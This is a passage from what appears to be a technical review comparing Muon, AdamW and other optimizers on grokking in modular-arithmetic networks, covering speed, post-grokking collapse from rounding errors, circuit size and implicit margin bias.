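Wang (2026), in *The Active Ingredient in Muon's Grokking*, tested these two features separately, on a one-layer transformer trained on 40% of the addition table modulo 97. AdamW always trained the embedding and the output layer, and only the rule for the hidden matrices changed. Full Muon orthogonalizes the momentum matrix and then multiplies the step by

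$$\gamma = \sqrt{\max(1,\ n_{\text{out}}/n_{\text{in}})}$$

where $n_{\text{out}}$ and $n_{\text{in}}$ are the matrix's numbers of outputs and inputs. The factor is 1 for a square matrix and 2 for a matrix with four times as many outputs as inputs.

Wang measured speed in two ways. The first crossing is the first step at which held-out accuracy reaches 95%. The sustained time is the step from which accuracy stays at or above 95% until the end of the run. The table gives averages over five runs at a learning rate of 0.001.

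| Rule for the hidden matrices | First crossing | Sustained time |
|---|---|---|
| Full Muon | 1,856 | 1,856 |
| Orthogonalization without scaling | 1,744 | 1,744 |
| Scaling without orthogonalization | 3,088 | 4,932 |
| AdamW | 2,372 | 4,488 |

Orthogonalization alone was as fast as full Muon, and scaling alone was no faster than AdamW. Wang concludes that the speed comes from orthogonalization.

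The order was similar on multiplication but not on subtraction, where full Muon needed 8,925 steps on average and failed to grok in one of five runs, while AdamW needed 5,850 and grokked in all five. Wang attributes Muon's slowness to the scaling factor, since removing it cut the time to 6,230 steps, but that is still slower than AdamW. The only variant that beat AdamW on subtraction used a cruder form of orthogonalization and needed 5,040 steps.

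### Direction or step length?

Orthogonalization gives all directions equal strength and also fixes the length of the step. Without it, SGD with momentum updates the hidden matrices, and its steps shrink with the gradient. At a learning rate of 0.001, these steps are tiny once the network has fitted the training data.

Some of the evidence suggests that step length matters a good deal. When Wang tripled the learning rate to 0.003, the variant without orthogonalization first crossed 95% after 938 steps, close to full Muon's 881. Janati, El Maghraoui and Belfatmi (2026), in *Post-Grokking Collapse at the Representation–Readout Interface in Muon-Trained Transformers*, went much further. They removed both the orthogonalization and the normalization of the step's length, and raised the learning rate to 0.3. Their network then grokked after 3,100 steps, whereas the best of nine ordinary Muon settings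 took 5,400. (The runs without orthogonalization later broke down with infinite or undefined losses, after more than 22,000 steps.)

Experiments with the number of Newton–Schulz iterations, which sets how closely Muon approximates true orthogonalization, also suggest that equal strengths across directions don't explain its speed. With the usual coefficients, a direction that starts with 1% of the dominant direction's strength has about 5% of it after one iteration and about 100% after five, so one iteration should be slower if equal strengths caused the speed. In eight runs without the scaling factor, one iteration was faster, with a first crossing at 1,395 steps instead of 1,630. But accuracy later collapsed in six of the eight runs, to as low as 23–38%, and the average sustained time was 3,800 steps.

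A rule that fixes the length of the step without equalizing its directions would separate the two explanations. Neither study tested one.

### A lower norm and a flatter spectrum

When they grokked, the networks trained with Muon also had a lower spectral norm (largest singular value) than those trained with AdamW, 5.5 compared with 15.9. Some of this difference follows directly from the update rules. At a learning rate of 0.001, one orthogonalized Muon step can raise the spectral norm of a square matrix by about 0.001. An Adam step on a 128-by-128 matrix can raise it by up to 0.128, if all entries of the step have the same sign. The lower norm may therefore be a by-product of Muon's update rule that has little to do with how soon the networks grok.

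Under AdamW, the embedding concentrated on a few frequencies, as in the circuit that Nanda and colleagues analyzed. Under Muon, its spectrum was nearly flat. A flat spectrum could mean that the embedding had stayed close to its random starting values, so Wang measured how far it had moved, relative to its starting size. This relative distance was between 0.99 and 1.00 for every optimizer. Wang takes this to rule out the explanation, but an embedding that kept its random pattern while weight decay shrank it almost to zero would also give a value of about 1.

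Janati and colleagues provide stronger evidence that the difference is real. They measured the features just before the output layer in networks that had solved the task. Under Muon, the power in these features was spread over the equivalent of 326 frequency pairs, compared with 5 under AdamW. This measurement doesn't establish whether such different weights also compute different functions.

### Rankings that reverse

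The choice between first crossing and sustained time can change which optimizer looks best. These are Wang's averages over four runs at a learning rate of 0.003:

| Optimizer | First crossing | Sustained time |
|---|---|---|
| One iteration, no scaling | 662 | 7,600 |
| Five iterations, no scaling | 731 | 7,019 |
| AdamW | 838 | 7,769 |
| Full Muon | 881 | 6,631 |

Full Muon is last by first crossing and first by sustained time.

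Sustained time is also imperfect because it depends on when the experimenter stops the run. If accuracy keeps dipping, the sustained time will be close to the end of the run, however long the run is. This probably explains an inconsistency in Wang's results for full Muon at a learning rate of 0.001. The first crossing was at 1,856 steps in both the main experiment and the learning-rate sweep, but the sustained time was 1,856 steps in the main experiment and 4,744 in the sweep. The runs in the sweep were probably longer and included later dips, since the longest average sustained times are just under 8,000 steps in the sweep and just under 5,000 in the main experiment. If so, full Muon looked stable in the main experiment only because the runs were short.

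### Collapse after grokking

Janati and colleagues trained networks for 100,000 steps on 30% of the addition table modulo 113. They checked accuracy every 100 steps and counted a network as having grokked at the first of five consecutive checks at or above 95%. Over five runs with different random seeds, the median time to grok was 5,400 steps with Muon and 8,300 with AdamW.

The networks trained with Muon did not keep this accuracy. In each run, accuracy was below 95% at between 137 and 321 of the roughly 950 later checks, and the lowest accuracy was 16%. AdamW was much more stable. One of its five runs never fell below 95%, and the other four fell below it at one or two checks, with a low of 28%. In a wider sweep, all nine Muon settings lost accuracy after grokking, as did four of the seven AdamW settings that grokked.

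Wang found the opposite, with Muon stable and AdamW unstable. Muon's results most likely differ because the runs were different lengths. In five Muon runs that Janati and colleagues examined closely, training and held-out accuracy were first both below 90% between steps 16,056 and 18,069, well after Wang's runs on addition appear to have ended.

Janati and colleagues also used a learning rate for the hidden matrices that was 30 times Wang's (0.03 versus 0.001). Orthogonalized steps stay the same length even when the gradient is almost zero, so a high learning rate keeps the weights moving long after the network has solved the task. But when Janati and colleagues cut the rate to 0.003 from step 6,000 onwards, all five networks still collapsed before step 100,000.

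AdamW's stability is partly due to how they chose its settings. They picked the fastest AdamW setting that had stayed above 95% in a one-run sweep. No Muon setting met that condition, so they picked the fastest one. Wang did not select for stability. But both studies ran AdamW at a learning rate of 0.001, so something other than the learning rate must have caused its dips in Wang's runs, such as the weight decay, the amount of training data or the architecture.

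### The slingshot

Thilak, Littwin and colleagues (2022) had already seen repeated collapses with Adam in *The Slingshot Mechanism*, when they trained a two-layer transformer on modular division without weight decay. After the network fitted the training data, it went through cycles, called slingshots, in which the norm of its last layer grew rapidly, the training loss spiked, and the norm levelled off. The features changed little while the norm grew but a lot around the spike, when held-out accuracy often jumped too. Without weight decay, the networks grokked almost only when slingshots occurred.

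Thilak and colleagues saw slingshots with Adam, AdamW and a related method, but not with SGD. When they raised Adam's constant ε from 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁵, neither slingshots nor grokking occurred within 500,000 steps. This does not prove that slingshots cause grokking, because the larger ε also shrinks Adam's updates when gradients are small, which could prevent grokking by itself. For a gradient of 3 × 10⁻⁹, the updates become hundreds of times smaller.

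*Grokking or Glitching?* (Liu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) traced the spikes to the rounding errors that Prieto and colleagues studied. With exact arithmetic, the gradients for all the answer scores sum to zero. When rounding removes the gradient for the right answer, only the small gradients for the wrong answers remain, and they push the output weights of all the answers away from the average feature vector. The shifted weights then push the average feature vector the other way, and the two make each other grow roughly exponentially.

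Eventually, the right answer's lead on some training pair falls below the rounding threshold, and that pair's gradient returns. In a typical case, the gradient jumps from about 3 × 10⁻⁹ to 1.2 × 10⁻⁷. Adam's denominator is still small, so the next step is about 4 × 10⁻⁴ per weight, about 40 times larger than before. This step disrupts the network's answers, and the loss spikes. With ε at 10⁻⁵, the same jump would produce a step of only about 10⁻⁶.

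Two interventions support this explanation. The spikes disappeared when Liu, Cao and colleagues used 64-bit arithmetic for the loss alone, and also when they forced the gradients to add up to zero. A spike can also occur without Adam. Plain gradient descent with a very large learning rate, switched on once the loss had reached zero, produced one at about the same time, though training never recovered.

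The spikes can still help. In modular division, each spike abruptly raised held-out accuracy, until it reached 100% after 500,000 training steps. One interpretation is that rounding errors stall training and a spike restarts it. Prieto and colleagues got a network to grok without weight decay by removing the rounding problem, so spikes are unnecessary if training doesn't stall.

### Repairing the collapse

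The same rounding errors contributed to the collapses under Muon. For five collapses, Janati and colleagues found the step that did the damage and combined parts of the network from just before it with parts from just after it. With the output layer from before the step and the features from after it, the network still scored 91–100% on held-out pairs. The reverse combination scored only 1–67%. The immediate damage was therefore in the output layer, which AdamW trains even in a "Muon" network.

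A small change to the output layer was enough because the average feature vector had grown to a length of more than 10,000. If a step changes an answer's output weights by 0.001 along that vector, the answer's score shifts by more than 10 for every input. The shift differs between answers, so a wrong answer can score highest on most inputs.

The hidden matrices, which Muon trained, also contributed to the collapse. In a separate 2,000-step test, freezing either these matrices or the output layer prevented a collapse.

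The features still contained the general solution after these collapses. When Janati and colleagues fitted a new output layer on the training pairs alone, the network answered 98–100% of the held-out pairs correctly.

One of two tested fixes freezes the embeddings and the output layer about 2,000 steps after the network groks, while Muon keeps training the hidden matrices. In five runs totaling 451,400 steps, no check fell below 95%. In a four-layer network, this fix reduced the number of checks below 90% from 1,353 to 66.

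The second fix computes the loss more accurately. With $z_y$ for the right answer's score and $z_j$ for the others, the loss is

$$\log\Bigl(1+\sum_{j\neq y} e^{\,z_j-z_y}\Bigr)$$

A standard routine can evaluate log(1 + x) without rounding away a tiny x. Five networks trained with this routine from step 6,000 onward had no collapses up to step 100,000, and their lowest measured accuracy was 98.86%.

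The accurate loss did not prevent collapse in networks with a normalization layer. All four new runs with these networks collapsed between steps 14,271 and 15,789, this time because of updates to the embedding. New output layers recovered between 3% and 94% of the held-out answers, so in some of these runs most of the general solution was no longer readable from the features. Rounding errors are therefore not the only cause of collapse.

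### Does gradient variance control entry to the general solution?

Acharya and Dhakal (2026), in *Grokking as a Variance-Limited Phase Transition*, propose a different role for Adam's denominator. They argue that the loss is much more sharply curved around the general solution than around the lookup table. Gradient descent with step size η is stable only where the curvature is below 2/η, because at higher curvature each step overshoots by more than the last. For Adam, which divides the gradient by $\sqrt v+\epsilon$, the condition becomes

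$$\text{curvature} < \frac{2}{\eta}\left(\sqrt{v}+\epsilon\right)$$

Here $v$ is the running average of the squared gradient, which they call the gradient variance. They attribute the delay to the time $v$ takes to grow, because after memorization it is too small for the network to settle at the general solution.

In an experiment that trained small perceptrons on modular addition with AdamW, the network with a modulus of 41 grokked after about 200,000 steps. The curvature at that point was 721 times the limit that ε alone would set.

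That ratio is less impressive than it sounds. At their learning rate of 10⁻⁴ and the usual ε of 10⁻⁸, the limit from ε alone is 0.0002, so the curvature would be only about 0.14. A $\sqrt v$ of about 7 × 10⁻⁶ would make that stable. Overshooting also tends to correct itself, because it makes the gradients larger, which raises $v$ and so the limit, and it is hard to see why this should take 200,000 steps.

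Weight decay is a simpler explanation. With their decay of 0.1, the delay law predicts that it takes about 115,000 steps for the squared norm to fall to a tenth of its value, which is the right order of magnitude. Their networks also generalized sooner when the decay was stronger.

Their results for ε are consistent with both explanations. On tasks of intermediate difficulty, networks grokked fastest with ε near 10⁻⁴, which would put the stability limit above the measured curvature from the start. This ε is ten times the value that stopped slingshots in the earlier experiments, so these networks probably grokked without slingshots.

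Acharya and Dhakal also trained networks using SGD with added random noise of equal strength in all directions. These networks reached about 60–80% held-out accuracy at best. Acharya and Dhakal conclude that full generalization requires the uneven noise of an adaptive optimizer. Pracher and colleagues provide a counterexample, since many of the networks they trained with SGD grokked on modular addition, although they used a squared-error loss.

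### Sign updates

Sign updates, a simpler rule than Adam, move every weight by η against the sign of its gradient. This is equivalent to Adam with β₁ and β₂ set to zero, so past gradients have no effect. *Physics of Skill Learning* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared the two on a small perceptron trained on 80% of the addition table modulo 59. After 10,000 steps without weight decay, held-out accuracy was about 90% with sign updates and near zero with Adam. With a weight decay of 0.03, sign updates generalized sooner than Adam.

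Liu, Liu and colleagues suspect that Adam's long memory of past gradients slows it down. This is plausible. If the gradients suddenly fell to a thousandth of their size after memorization, Adam's denominator, with the usual β₂ of 0.999, would take about 13,800 steps to shrink by the same factor. That is longer than the whole run, and Adam's steps would be too small until then.

A smaller β₂ or a higher learning rate might therefore give Adam the same benefit. The comparison used a learning rate of 0.001 for both Adam and sign updates, but sign updates move every weight by the full 0.001 at each step, while Adam often moves weights by less. Muon's steps do not shrink with the gradient either, which may be part of why Muon and sign updates both generalize early.

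### How much of the gap is tuning?

In the two sweeps by Janati and colleagues, the time to grok depended heavily on the settings. Among the settings that worked, AdamW took from 6,300 to 62,900 steps and Muon took from 5,400 to 28,100. Both ranges are much wider than the gap between the optimizers' best times. The fastest AdamW setting was only 17% slower than the fastest Muon setting, but it was very unstable. With other seeds, three of five runs never held 95%.

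Much of the variation follows ηλ, the fraction by which decay shrinks the weights at each step. The table groups the sweep results by this fraction, with one run per setting.

| Shrinkage per step | AdamW, steps to grok | Muon, steps to grok |
|---|---|---|
| About 0.01 | 6,300 | 7,200 |
| 0.003 | 8,200 and 8,500 | 5,400 and 8,500 |
| About 0.001 | 25,500, 52,500 and 62,900 | 6,000, 9,000 and 28,100 |
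| 0.0003 | 49,500, and one failure | 14,400 and 19,500 |

The two optimizers took about equally long with strong decay, but Muon was usually several times faster with weaker decay. The last row is not a fair comparison, because the fraction for Muon applies only to the hidden matrices. In the Muon runs, AdamW trained the embeddings with its own settings and shrank them by a fraction of 0.001 per step. In the row for about 0.001, the embeddings therefore shrank about equally fast under both optimizers, and Muon still tended to be faster. Tuning explains much of the gap in these sweeps, but probably not all.

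Muon's clearest advantage is that it works over a wider range of settings and conditions. Networks grokked at all nine Muon settings, compared with seven of eleven for AdamW. With only 20% of the table for training, Muon grokked after 15,100 steps, while AdamW still had not after 100,000. But AdamW was still using the settings chosen for the larger training set.

Counting steps also overstates Muon's speed advantage, because each of its steps takes longer to compute. In a two-layer network, Muon needed 2,300 steps and 133 seconds, while AdamW needed 5,100 steps and 170 seconds.

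*Second-Order Muon Done Right* (Che, 2026) reports the largest gap, between Muon and a variant called Go-MUON. Go-MUON rescales the momentum matrix using statistics of the layer's inputs and gradients before orthogonalizing it, then applies the same rescaling to the result. Networks trained with either method fitted half of the addition table in 64 to 68 updates. Go-MUON then reached 99% held-out accuracy at update 290 for modulus 103 and update 220 for modulus 107, compared with 2,320 and 4,520 for Muon.

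The ratios of 8 and 20 come from one run per modulus and two learning rates per optimizer. Muon's time almost doubled between two nearly identical tasks, which suggests that chance strongly affects the result. Che tried Muon only at learning rates of 0.16 and 0.32, and the lower rate did better, so an even lower rate might have been faster. Janati and colleagues used rates no higher than 0.03 for Muon.

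The result for modulus 107 also depends on the measure. The 99% criterion required accuracy to hold for only five consecutive checks, and Go-MUON's accuracy was below 99% again as late as update 4,470. It stayed at or above 99% only from update 4,480, slightly before Muon first met the criterion at update 4,520.

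## Do different optimizers learn different solutions to the same task?

Two optimizers that fit the same training data can differ in how quickly they fit it, in the weights they reach, and in the outputs those weights give on unseen inputs. Evidence for one of these differences is not evidence for the others. For example, networks with different weights can compute the same function. A ReLU neuron passes positive values through and turns negative ones into zero, so doubling its incoming weights and bias and halving its outgoing weights leaves the network's outputs unchanged.

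Two networks that have fully grokked modular addition give the same answer to every pair, so the optimizer can only have changed how quickly they learned or what weights they ended up with. To find differences in the functions networks learn, researchers need tasks where networks with equally good training scores can disagree on other inputs.

### One pattern at a time or all at once

The order in which a network learns patterns could affect which solution it ends with. Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath (2026), in *To Use or not to Use Muon*, worked out this order for a two-layer linear network, which multiplies its input by two weight matrices with nothing in between. The training data contain several patterns, each linking an input direction to an output direction with some strength $s$. The derivation assumes uncorrelated inputs of equal variance, very small starting weights and weights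 already aligned with the patterns. Each pattern then develops independently. If σ is the strength the network has learned so far, gradient descent changes it at the rate

$$\frac{d\sigma}{dt} = 2\sigma(s-\sigma)$$

The factor σ appears because each layer's gradient is multiplied by the weights of the other layer. While σ is small, it grows like $e^{2st}$, so strong patterns grow much faster than weak ones. The time to learn a pattern is proportional to 1/s, apart from a logarithmic factor that depends on the starting value.

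For the comparison, they simplified Muon to spectral gradient descent, which orthogonalizes the gradient exactly and has no momentum. The result for this method builds on work by Bhavya Vasudeva and colleagues. Orthogonalization removes the differences in gradient size, so in both layers every unfinished pattern grows at the same constant rate. Starting from zero, the product of the two layers is

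$$\sigma(t) = \min(t^2, s)$$

and a pattern is complete at time $\sqrt{s}$. The table compares a strong pattern with $s = 9$ and a weak one with $s = 1$. For gradient descent, σ starts at 0.001 and counts as learned at 99% of its target.

| | Gradient descent | Spectral gradient descent |
|---|---|---|
| Time to learn the strong pattern | 0.76 | 3 |
| Time to learn the weak pattern | 5.75 | 1 |
| Progress on the other pattern when the first is learned | 0.5% | 11% |

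The time units of the two columns are not comparable, but the order in which the patterns are learned is. Gradient descent learns the strong pattern while the weak one is still almost absent. Spectral gradient descent learns both at once and finishes the weak one first, because there is less of it to learn.

Gradient descent therefore learns simpler solutions before reaching the full one, a form of simplicity bias. Dragutinović and colleagues found a similar contrast for attention heads, the parts of a transformer that move information between positions. In a simplified attention model with 20 heads and two patterns to learn, gradient descent activated only as many heads as the task needed, while the orthogonalized method activated all of them.

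### Tasks where the answers differ

The theory predicts that neither method is always better, and an experiment with two competing cues supports this. Dragutinović and colleagues added a pixel to images of handwritten digits, with its position indicating the digit, so a small convolutional network could classify the training images by either shape or pixel position. When they then paired each digit with the pixel position for a different digit, the network trained with SGD mostly classified by shape, while the one trained with Muon mostly classified by pixel position. A separate output layer could read both cues perfectly from either network's last hidden layer, so the optimizers differed in how much the final answer relied on each cue.

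On digits without the pixel, SGD reached a higher peak accuracy than Muon when the training pixel had been faint, and Muon reached a higher peak when it had been bright. This fits the theory that SGD learns a faint pixel late and a bright one early, while Muon learns the shape and the pixel together. However, peak accuracy is the best score at any point in training, and someone who had only images with the pixel could not tell when to stop.

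Their routing task tested whether a network finds a structure that several tasks share. The network had to map the numbers 1 to 4 to the same four vectors for every combination of seven input sources and seven output channels. Each source used its own code for the numbers and had its own input layer, and each channel had its own output layer. Every combination shared one 64-by-64 hidden layer. Training covered only 14 of the 49 combinations.

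The networks trained with SGD and spectral gradient descent both fitted these 14 combinations. The SGD network also gave the right vectors for the 35 unseen combinations, but the spectral gradient descent network did poorly on them. The SGD network's hidden layer had an effective rank of about four, which is all the task requires, while the spectral gradient descent network spread its solution over many more directions.

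The number of routes explains SGD's advantage. A hidden direction that serves all 14 combinations gets a gradient from each, while a direction that serves only one gets a gradient from that one alone. Under gradient descent, shared directions therefore grow faster and fit the task before the separate ones have developed, a head start that orthogonalization removes.

### The unseen skip

The third experiment used a two-layer transformer and full Muon, with momentum. The network received the numbers 1 to 8 in cyclic order with a fixed skip and had to predict the next one. For example, a skip of 2 gives 3, 5, 7, 1, 3, and a skip of −2 gives 3, 1, 7, 5, 3. Dragutinović and colleagues trained on skips of 1, 2, 3, −1 and −3 and tested on −2. The network predicted the unseen skip nearly as well as a skip of 2 when trained with SGD, but did poorly when trained with Muon. The result was similar when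 they held out −1 instead, and with three or four heads per layer.

At least two rules could explain the SGD network's low loss on the unseen skip. The network could compute the skip from the last two numbers and add it to the last one. It could also copy the number from eight places back, which would be right for any skip, except near the start, because every sequence repeats after at most eight numbers.

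SGD's advantage was also fragile. It disappeared when the usual classification loss replaced squared error, when layer normalization or feed-forward layers were added, or when the rank of each head was reduced from 12 to 8 or 4. Ordinary language models use the classification loss, normalization and feed-forward layers. Adam and AdamW also failed on the unseen skip, so the experiment gives no reason to prefer them to Muon.

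Stronger weight decay did not help Muon avoid the failure, and neither did introducing the skips gradually. AdamW did better when the experimenters unfroze the weights one head at a time, and row by row within each head, although success varied greatly with the learning rate. This supports the idea that the order of learning matters. But Muon also failed with only one head, so competition between heads cannot be the whole explanation.

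### Noise, momentum and rare patterns

Random noise in the gradient may be part of the problem, because orthogonalization and Adam's division both enlarge weak signals. Ravi and Sridhar, in *Pre-Normalization Momentum Governs Optimizer-Induced Rank Bias*, studied this in deep matrix factorization, where the product of several weight matrices must match a target matrix. Adam reliably found low-rank solutions. RMSProp, which is essentially Adam without the running average of the gradient, overshot and made weak directions too strong.

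The difference comes from averaging the gradient before dividing it by its typical size. If the noise is independent from step to step, the average has only a fraction of its variance:

$$\frac{1-\beta_1}{1+\beta_1}$$

With the usual β₁ of 0.9, the noise shrinks to about 23% of its original size. Adam's low-rank solutions became stable only when β₁ was at least about 0.7, and averaging after the division did not work. The routing experiment orthogonalized small random batches without momentum, so full Muon might do better there. But in the skip experiment, Muon failed even with a momentum of 0.95.

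Muon can also do better than SGD on unseen inputs, possibly because of the irrelevant parts of the data. In *The Conflict Between Logic and Memory*, Zhang and Liu (2026) trained networks with one hidden layer on three types of examples, which made up 60%, 30% and 10% of the data. In each type, the label was the product of two hidden signs, +1 or −1, so neither sign alone predicted the label. The inputs also contained pure noise. The table shows accuracy on the rarest type, where chance is 50%.

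| | SGD with momentum | Adam | Muon |
|---|---|---|---|
| All weights trained | 55.6% | 56.0% | 67.6% |
| Weights from the noise inputs frozen | 84.9% | 88.6% | 84.4% |

Freezing the weights from the noise inputs helped all three optimizers and removed Muon's lead, even though the rare type was as rare as before. Muon's equal treatment of strong and weak patterns therefore cannot fully explain its lead, and how each optimizer adapts to the noise must matter too.

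The ranking reversed on parity, where the label is the product of $k$ hidden signs and no smaller group of them helps predict it. All three optimizers did well up to $k = 8$. At $k = 10$, SGD with momentum reached 84.8%, Adam 78.1% and Muon 75.0%, and from $k = 13$ all were near chance. The training budget was fixed, so the gap may reflect a difference in speed that longer training might have closed.

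### The same algorithm in more or fewer neurons

Modular addition is a clearer example of different weights implementing the same algorithm. In *Grokking Can Be Steered*, Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues (2026) distinguish a network's algorithm, the calculation it performs, from its circuit, the neurons that carry out the calculation. They found that the learning rule, which includes both the optimizer and the method that computes each neuron's learning signal, determines the size of the circuit.

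To measure circuit size, they took the norm $a_j$ of each neuron's outgoing weights and calculated an effective number of neurons:

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_j a_j\right)^2}{\sum_j a_j^2}$$

Four neurons with norms 1, 1, 0 and 0 count as two. With norms 3, 1, 0 and 0, they count as 1.6, because one of the two nonzero norms is three times the other.

Sager and colleagues' standard network was a perceptron with two hidden layers of 256 neurons, trained with Adam on 60% of the addition table modulo 31. Its first hidden layer had about 154 effective neurons, and about 84 neurons were nearly unused. They then rescaled the gradient of each neuron's incoming weights to the same length at every step, keeping its direction, before passing it to Adam. This raised the number of effective neurons to 254, while held-out accuracy fell slightly, from 99.8% to 97.6%.

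Replacing Adam with Muon made little difference to circuit size. Networks trained with Muon and six other optimizers effectively used 47–61% of the layer, compared with about 60% for Adam. Nero, which normalizes the gradient separately for each neuron, was the exception at 99%. Sharing one scaling factor between two neurons reduced this to 75%, and sharing it among eight or more left the circuit as small as under Adam.

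### Why some neurons fall out of use

The cause is the balance between each neuron's gradient and its weight decay. These networks used the older form of decay, which is added to the gradient before Adam rescales it. Suppose decay adds a term of size 0.01 for two neurons whose gradients are 0.1 and 0.001. Adam gives both a step of about the same size, but the first neuron's step mostly follows its gradient, while the second's mostly shrinks its weights, so the second neuron gradually stops contributing.

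Sager and colleagues confirmed this with two tests. When they left the gradients alone and adjusted each neuron's decay to match its gradient, the network used 99% of the layer. When they equalized the gradients but scaled the decay by the same factors, which preserved the original balance between the two, the network used 57%.

The effect is therefore much smaller with AdamW, which applies weight decay separately from the gradient. The perceptron trained with AdamW already used 91% of the layer, and equalizing the gradients raised this only to 96%. In a transformer like the one Nanda and colleagues analyzed, the figure was 95.5% with or without equalized gradients. Much of the learning rule's effect on the solution here depends on how weight decay enters the update.

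The circuit shrinks during the grokking delay. The standard network effectively used over 99% of the layer when it first fitted the training data, but only 59–67% by the time held-out accuracy reached 95%. When Sager and colleagues switched a grokked network to equal gradients, its circuit grew to use more than 95% of the layer within 300 epochs, and the network still answered over 98% of held-out pairs correctly. After they switched back, the circuit shrank much more slowly than it had grown, and it was still shrinking after 30,000 epochs.

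Two networks that give nearly the same answers can thus respond differently to later changes:

| Test on the first hidden layer or the whole network | Small circuit | Large circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Most damaging neurons removed before accuracy falls below 50% | 23 | 61 |
| Share of neurons removable, smallest first, with accuracy above 90% | 62% | 20% |
| Epochs to learn subtraction | 640 | 1,540 |
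| Epochs to learn multiplication | 1,800 | 1,940 |

A new network needed 1,410 epochs to learn subtraction and 1,200 to learn multiplication, so only the small circuit sped up learning, and only for subtraction. Much of that speedup came from the circuit's spare neurons. When the experimenters removed them, learning subtraction took almost twice as long.

### Checking that the algorithm is the same

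Sager and colleagues looked for the Fourier calculation in networks trained with each learning rule that grokked. They fitted the networks' answer scores with sine and cosine waves of (a + b − c), where c is the candidate answer. For the optimizers, the fitted waves explained 46–56% of the variation in the scores, with 50% for Muon and 54% for Adam. In the standard network and the one with equal gradients, the fitted waves alone gave the right answer for every held-out pair.

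They also checked for the pizza algorithm, a known alternative in which the strength of the right answer's score depends on the difference between the two inputs. A statistic that is below 0.6 for pizza networks was above 0.97 for every rule. The scores of Muon and Adam networks had a correlation of 0.41, the same as between Adam networks trained from different starting weights.

This is good evidence for a shared algorithm, but about half of the variation in the scores remains unexplained. For Adam, the unexplained part correlated at only 0.24 between runs, so it does not look like a second shared algorithm.

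Some learning rules did not produce grokking within 15,000 epochs, including one that passed only the sign of each gradient to Adam. Liu, Liu and colleagues reported fast grokking with sign updates, but they applied the signs directly. Inside Adam, the signs stay large after memorization and probably outweigh the small decay term added to them. Under all the rules that failed, large weights remained in directions that had no effect on the training answers, as expected if decay could not shrink them.

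Muon was also slow here, with a grokking delay of about 7,500 epochs compared with about 1,400 for Adam. Both had the same learning rate, but in a layer of this width, Muon's orthogonalized step changes a typical weight by only about a sixteenth as much as a full Adam step. The comparison is therefore weak evidence of how fast a tuned Muon would be.

### Do the different embeddings contradict this?

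Wang found that Muon leaves a nearly flat embedding spectrum, whereas AdamW concentrates it on a few frequencies. Both optimizers could still learn the same algorithm, because the Fourier circuit can use a few frequencies or all of them. Sager and colleagues allowed every frequency in their fit, so it could match both kinds of network.

The training setups differed too. Wang trained the embedding with AdamW, whereas the perceptron had no separate embedding and used Muon for its first layer. A modulus of 31 also has only 15 distinct frequencies, compared with 48 for a modulus of 97, so there is less room for the optimizers to differ.

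The networks that Janati and colleagues studied are harder to reconcile. The sum a + b modulo 113 has only 56 distinct frequencies, but the Muon features were spread over the equivalent of 326 frequency pairs, so they must have contained much that does not depend on the sum alone. This could be leftover memorization or part of another method. Fitting those networks' answer scores with the same waves would help determine which.

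*Optimizer-Model Consistency* (2026) reports that language models trained with different optimizers also end with different weights, but these solutions can be connected. *Optimizer-Induced Mode Connectivity* (2026) describes a path between AdamW and Muon solutions along which the loss on the training domain rises only slightly. On other text, the loss along part of the path was lower than a weighted average of the losses at its two ends, which does not imply that any intermediate model had lower loss than the better of the two original models.

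### What each optimizer maximizes

For some networks, the optimizer provably affects the final function. The proof concerns the margin, which is the smallest amount by which the right answer outscores the wrong one on any training example, after the weights are scaled to a standard size. How that size is measured depends on the optimizer.

A linear classifier with two weights shows the consequence. It outputs "yes" when $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$ is positive, and it is trained on one "yes" example at (2, 1) and one "no" example at (−2, −1). Gradient descent from zero moves the weights in the direction (2, 1), which gives the largest margin among weight vectors of the same Euclidean length. Adam takes equal steps in both weights and moves in the direction (1, 1), which gives the largest margin among weight vectors with the same largest absolute weight. Both solutions classify the training data perfectly,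 but they disagree on a new input at (1, −1.5). The gradient descent solution gives a score of 2 − 1.5 = 0.5 and outputs "yes", while the Adam solution gives 1 − 1.5 = −0.5 and outputs "no".

Gronich and Vardi (2026), in *The Implicit Bias of Adam and Muon on Smooth Homogeneous Neural Networks*, extended this result from linear models to smooth networks whose output scales with a fixed power of the weights' size. They proved which margin each optimizer favours:

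| Optimizer | Measure of weight size |
|---|---|
| Gradient descent with momentum | Ordinary length of all weights together |
| Adam | Largest single weight |
| Muon | Largest singular value of any weight matrix |

When Muon trains the matrices and Adam trains the rest, the measure combines the last two, and the ratio of Muon's learning rate to Adam's determines their relative weight. The solution can therefore depend on the ratio the experimenter chooses.

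The proof assumes a suitably decaying learning rate, no weight decay, a negligible ε in Adam, and weights whose direction converges while the network keeps classifying every training example correctly. The limit then satisfies the first-order conditions for a maximum margin but may not have the largest possible margin. In an experiment, Gronich and Vardi trained two-layer networks to tell odd from even digits in 2,048 images, until the loss reached 10⁻⁸. Averaged over ten runs, each type of optimizer achieved a larger margin than the others by its own measure.

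Most grokking experiments do not meet these assumptions because they use weight decay, and ordinary transformers do not scale in the required way. The theorem also does not determine which margin works best on unseen inputs, and in the two-weight example either answer could be right.

### Equal error, different forecasts

Noisy data make it especially easy for different functions to have the same score. If the true value is 10, forecasts of 9 and 11 have equal errors. *Same Error, Different Function* (Cortesi, Crippa et al., 2026) studied forecasts of how much S&P 500 stock prices would vary the next day. The researchers combined four network types with SGD, Adam and Muon, tuned the settings for each combination, trained each combination 13 times and tested the trained networks on 564,795 observations.

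Average errors were so close that 59 of the 66 comparisons between combinations showed no statistically significant difference. A simple linear model with hand-chosen averages of past volatility had a lower average error than any of the networks.

Cortesi and colleagues trained pairs of networks with the same starting weights and data order, changing only the optimizer and its tuned settings. In 11 of 12 comparisons, the two networks' forecasts were 1.3 to 7.8 times further apart than those of repeated runs with either optimizer. The exception was Adam against Muon in the transformer. The gaps between forecasts were 5–17% of the typical forecast error, even though the sizes of the errors differed by less than 0.7%.

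The networks also relied on different parts of the past. One recurrent network relied more on recent days when trained with Adam, but also gave weight to a band of days further back when trained with Muon. Such differences can matter when people act on the forecasts. Two portfolios based on perceptron forecasts had similar risk-adjusted returns before trading costs, but one required about 55% more trading. Which optimizer led to the least trading depended on the type of network.

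Some of these differences may come from how far training had progressed. When Cortesi and colleagues continued training the SGD-trained perceptron at a tenth of the learning rate, its loss kept falling and the loss's maximum curvature rose from about 29 to 85. SGD had therefore not reached a minimum, and with more training its forecasts might have moved closer to Adam's or further away.

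## What does filtering the gradient do?

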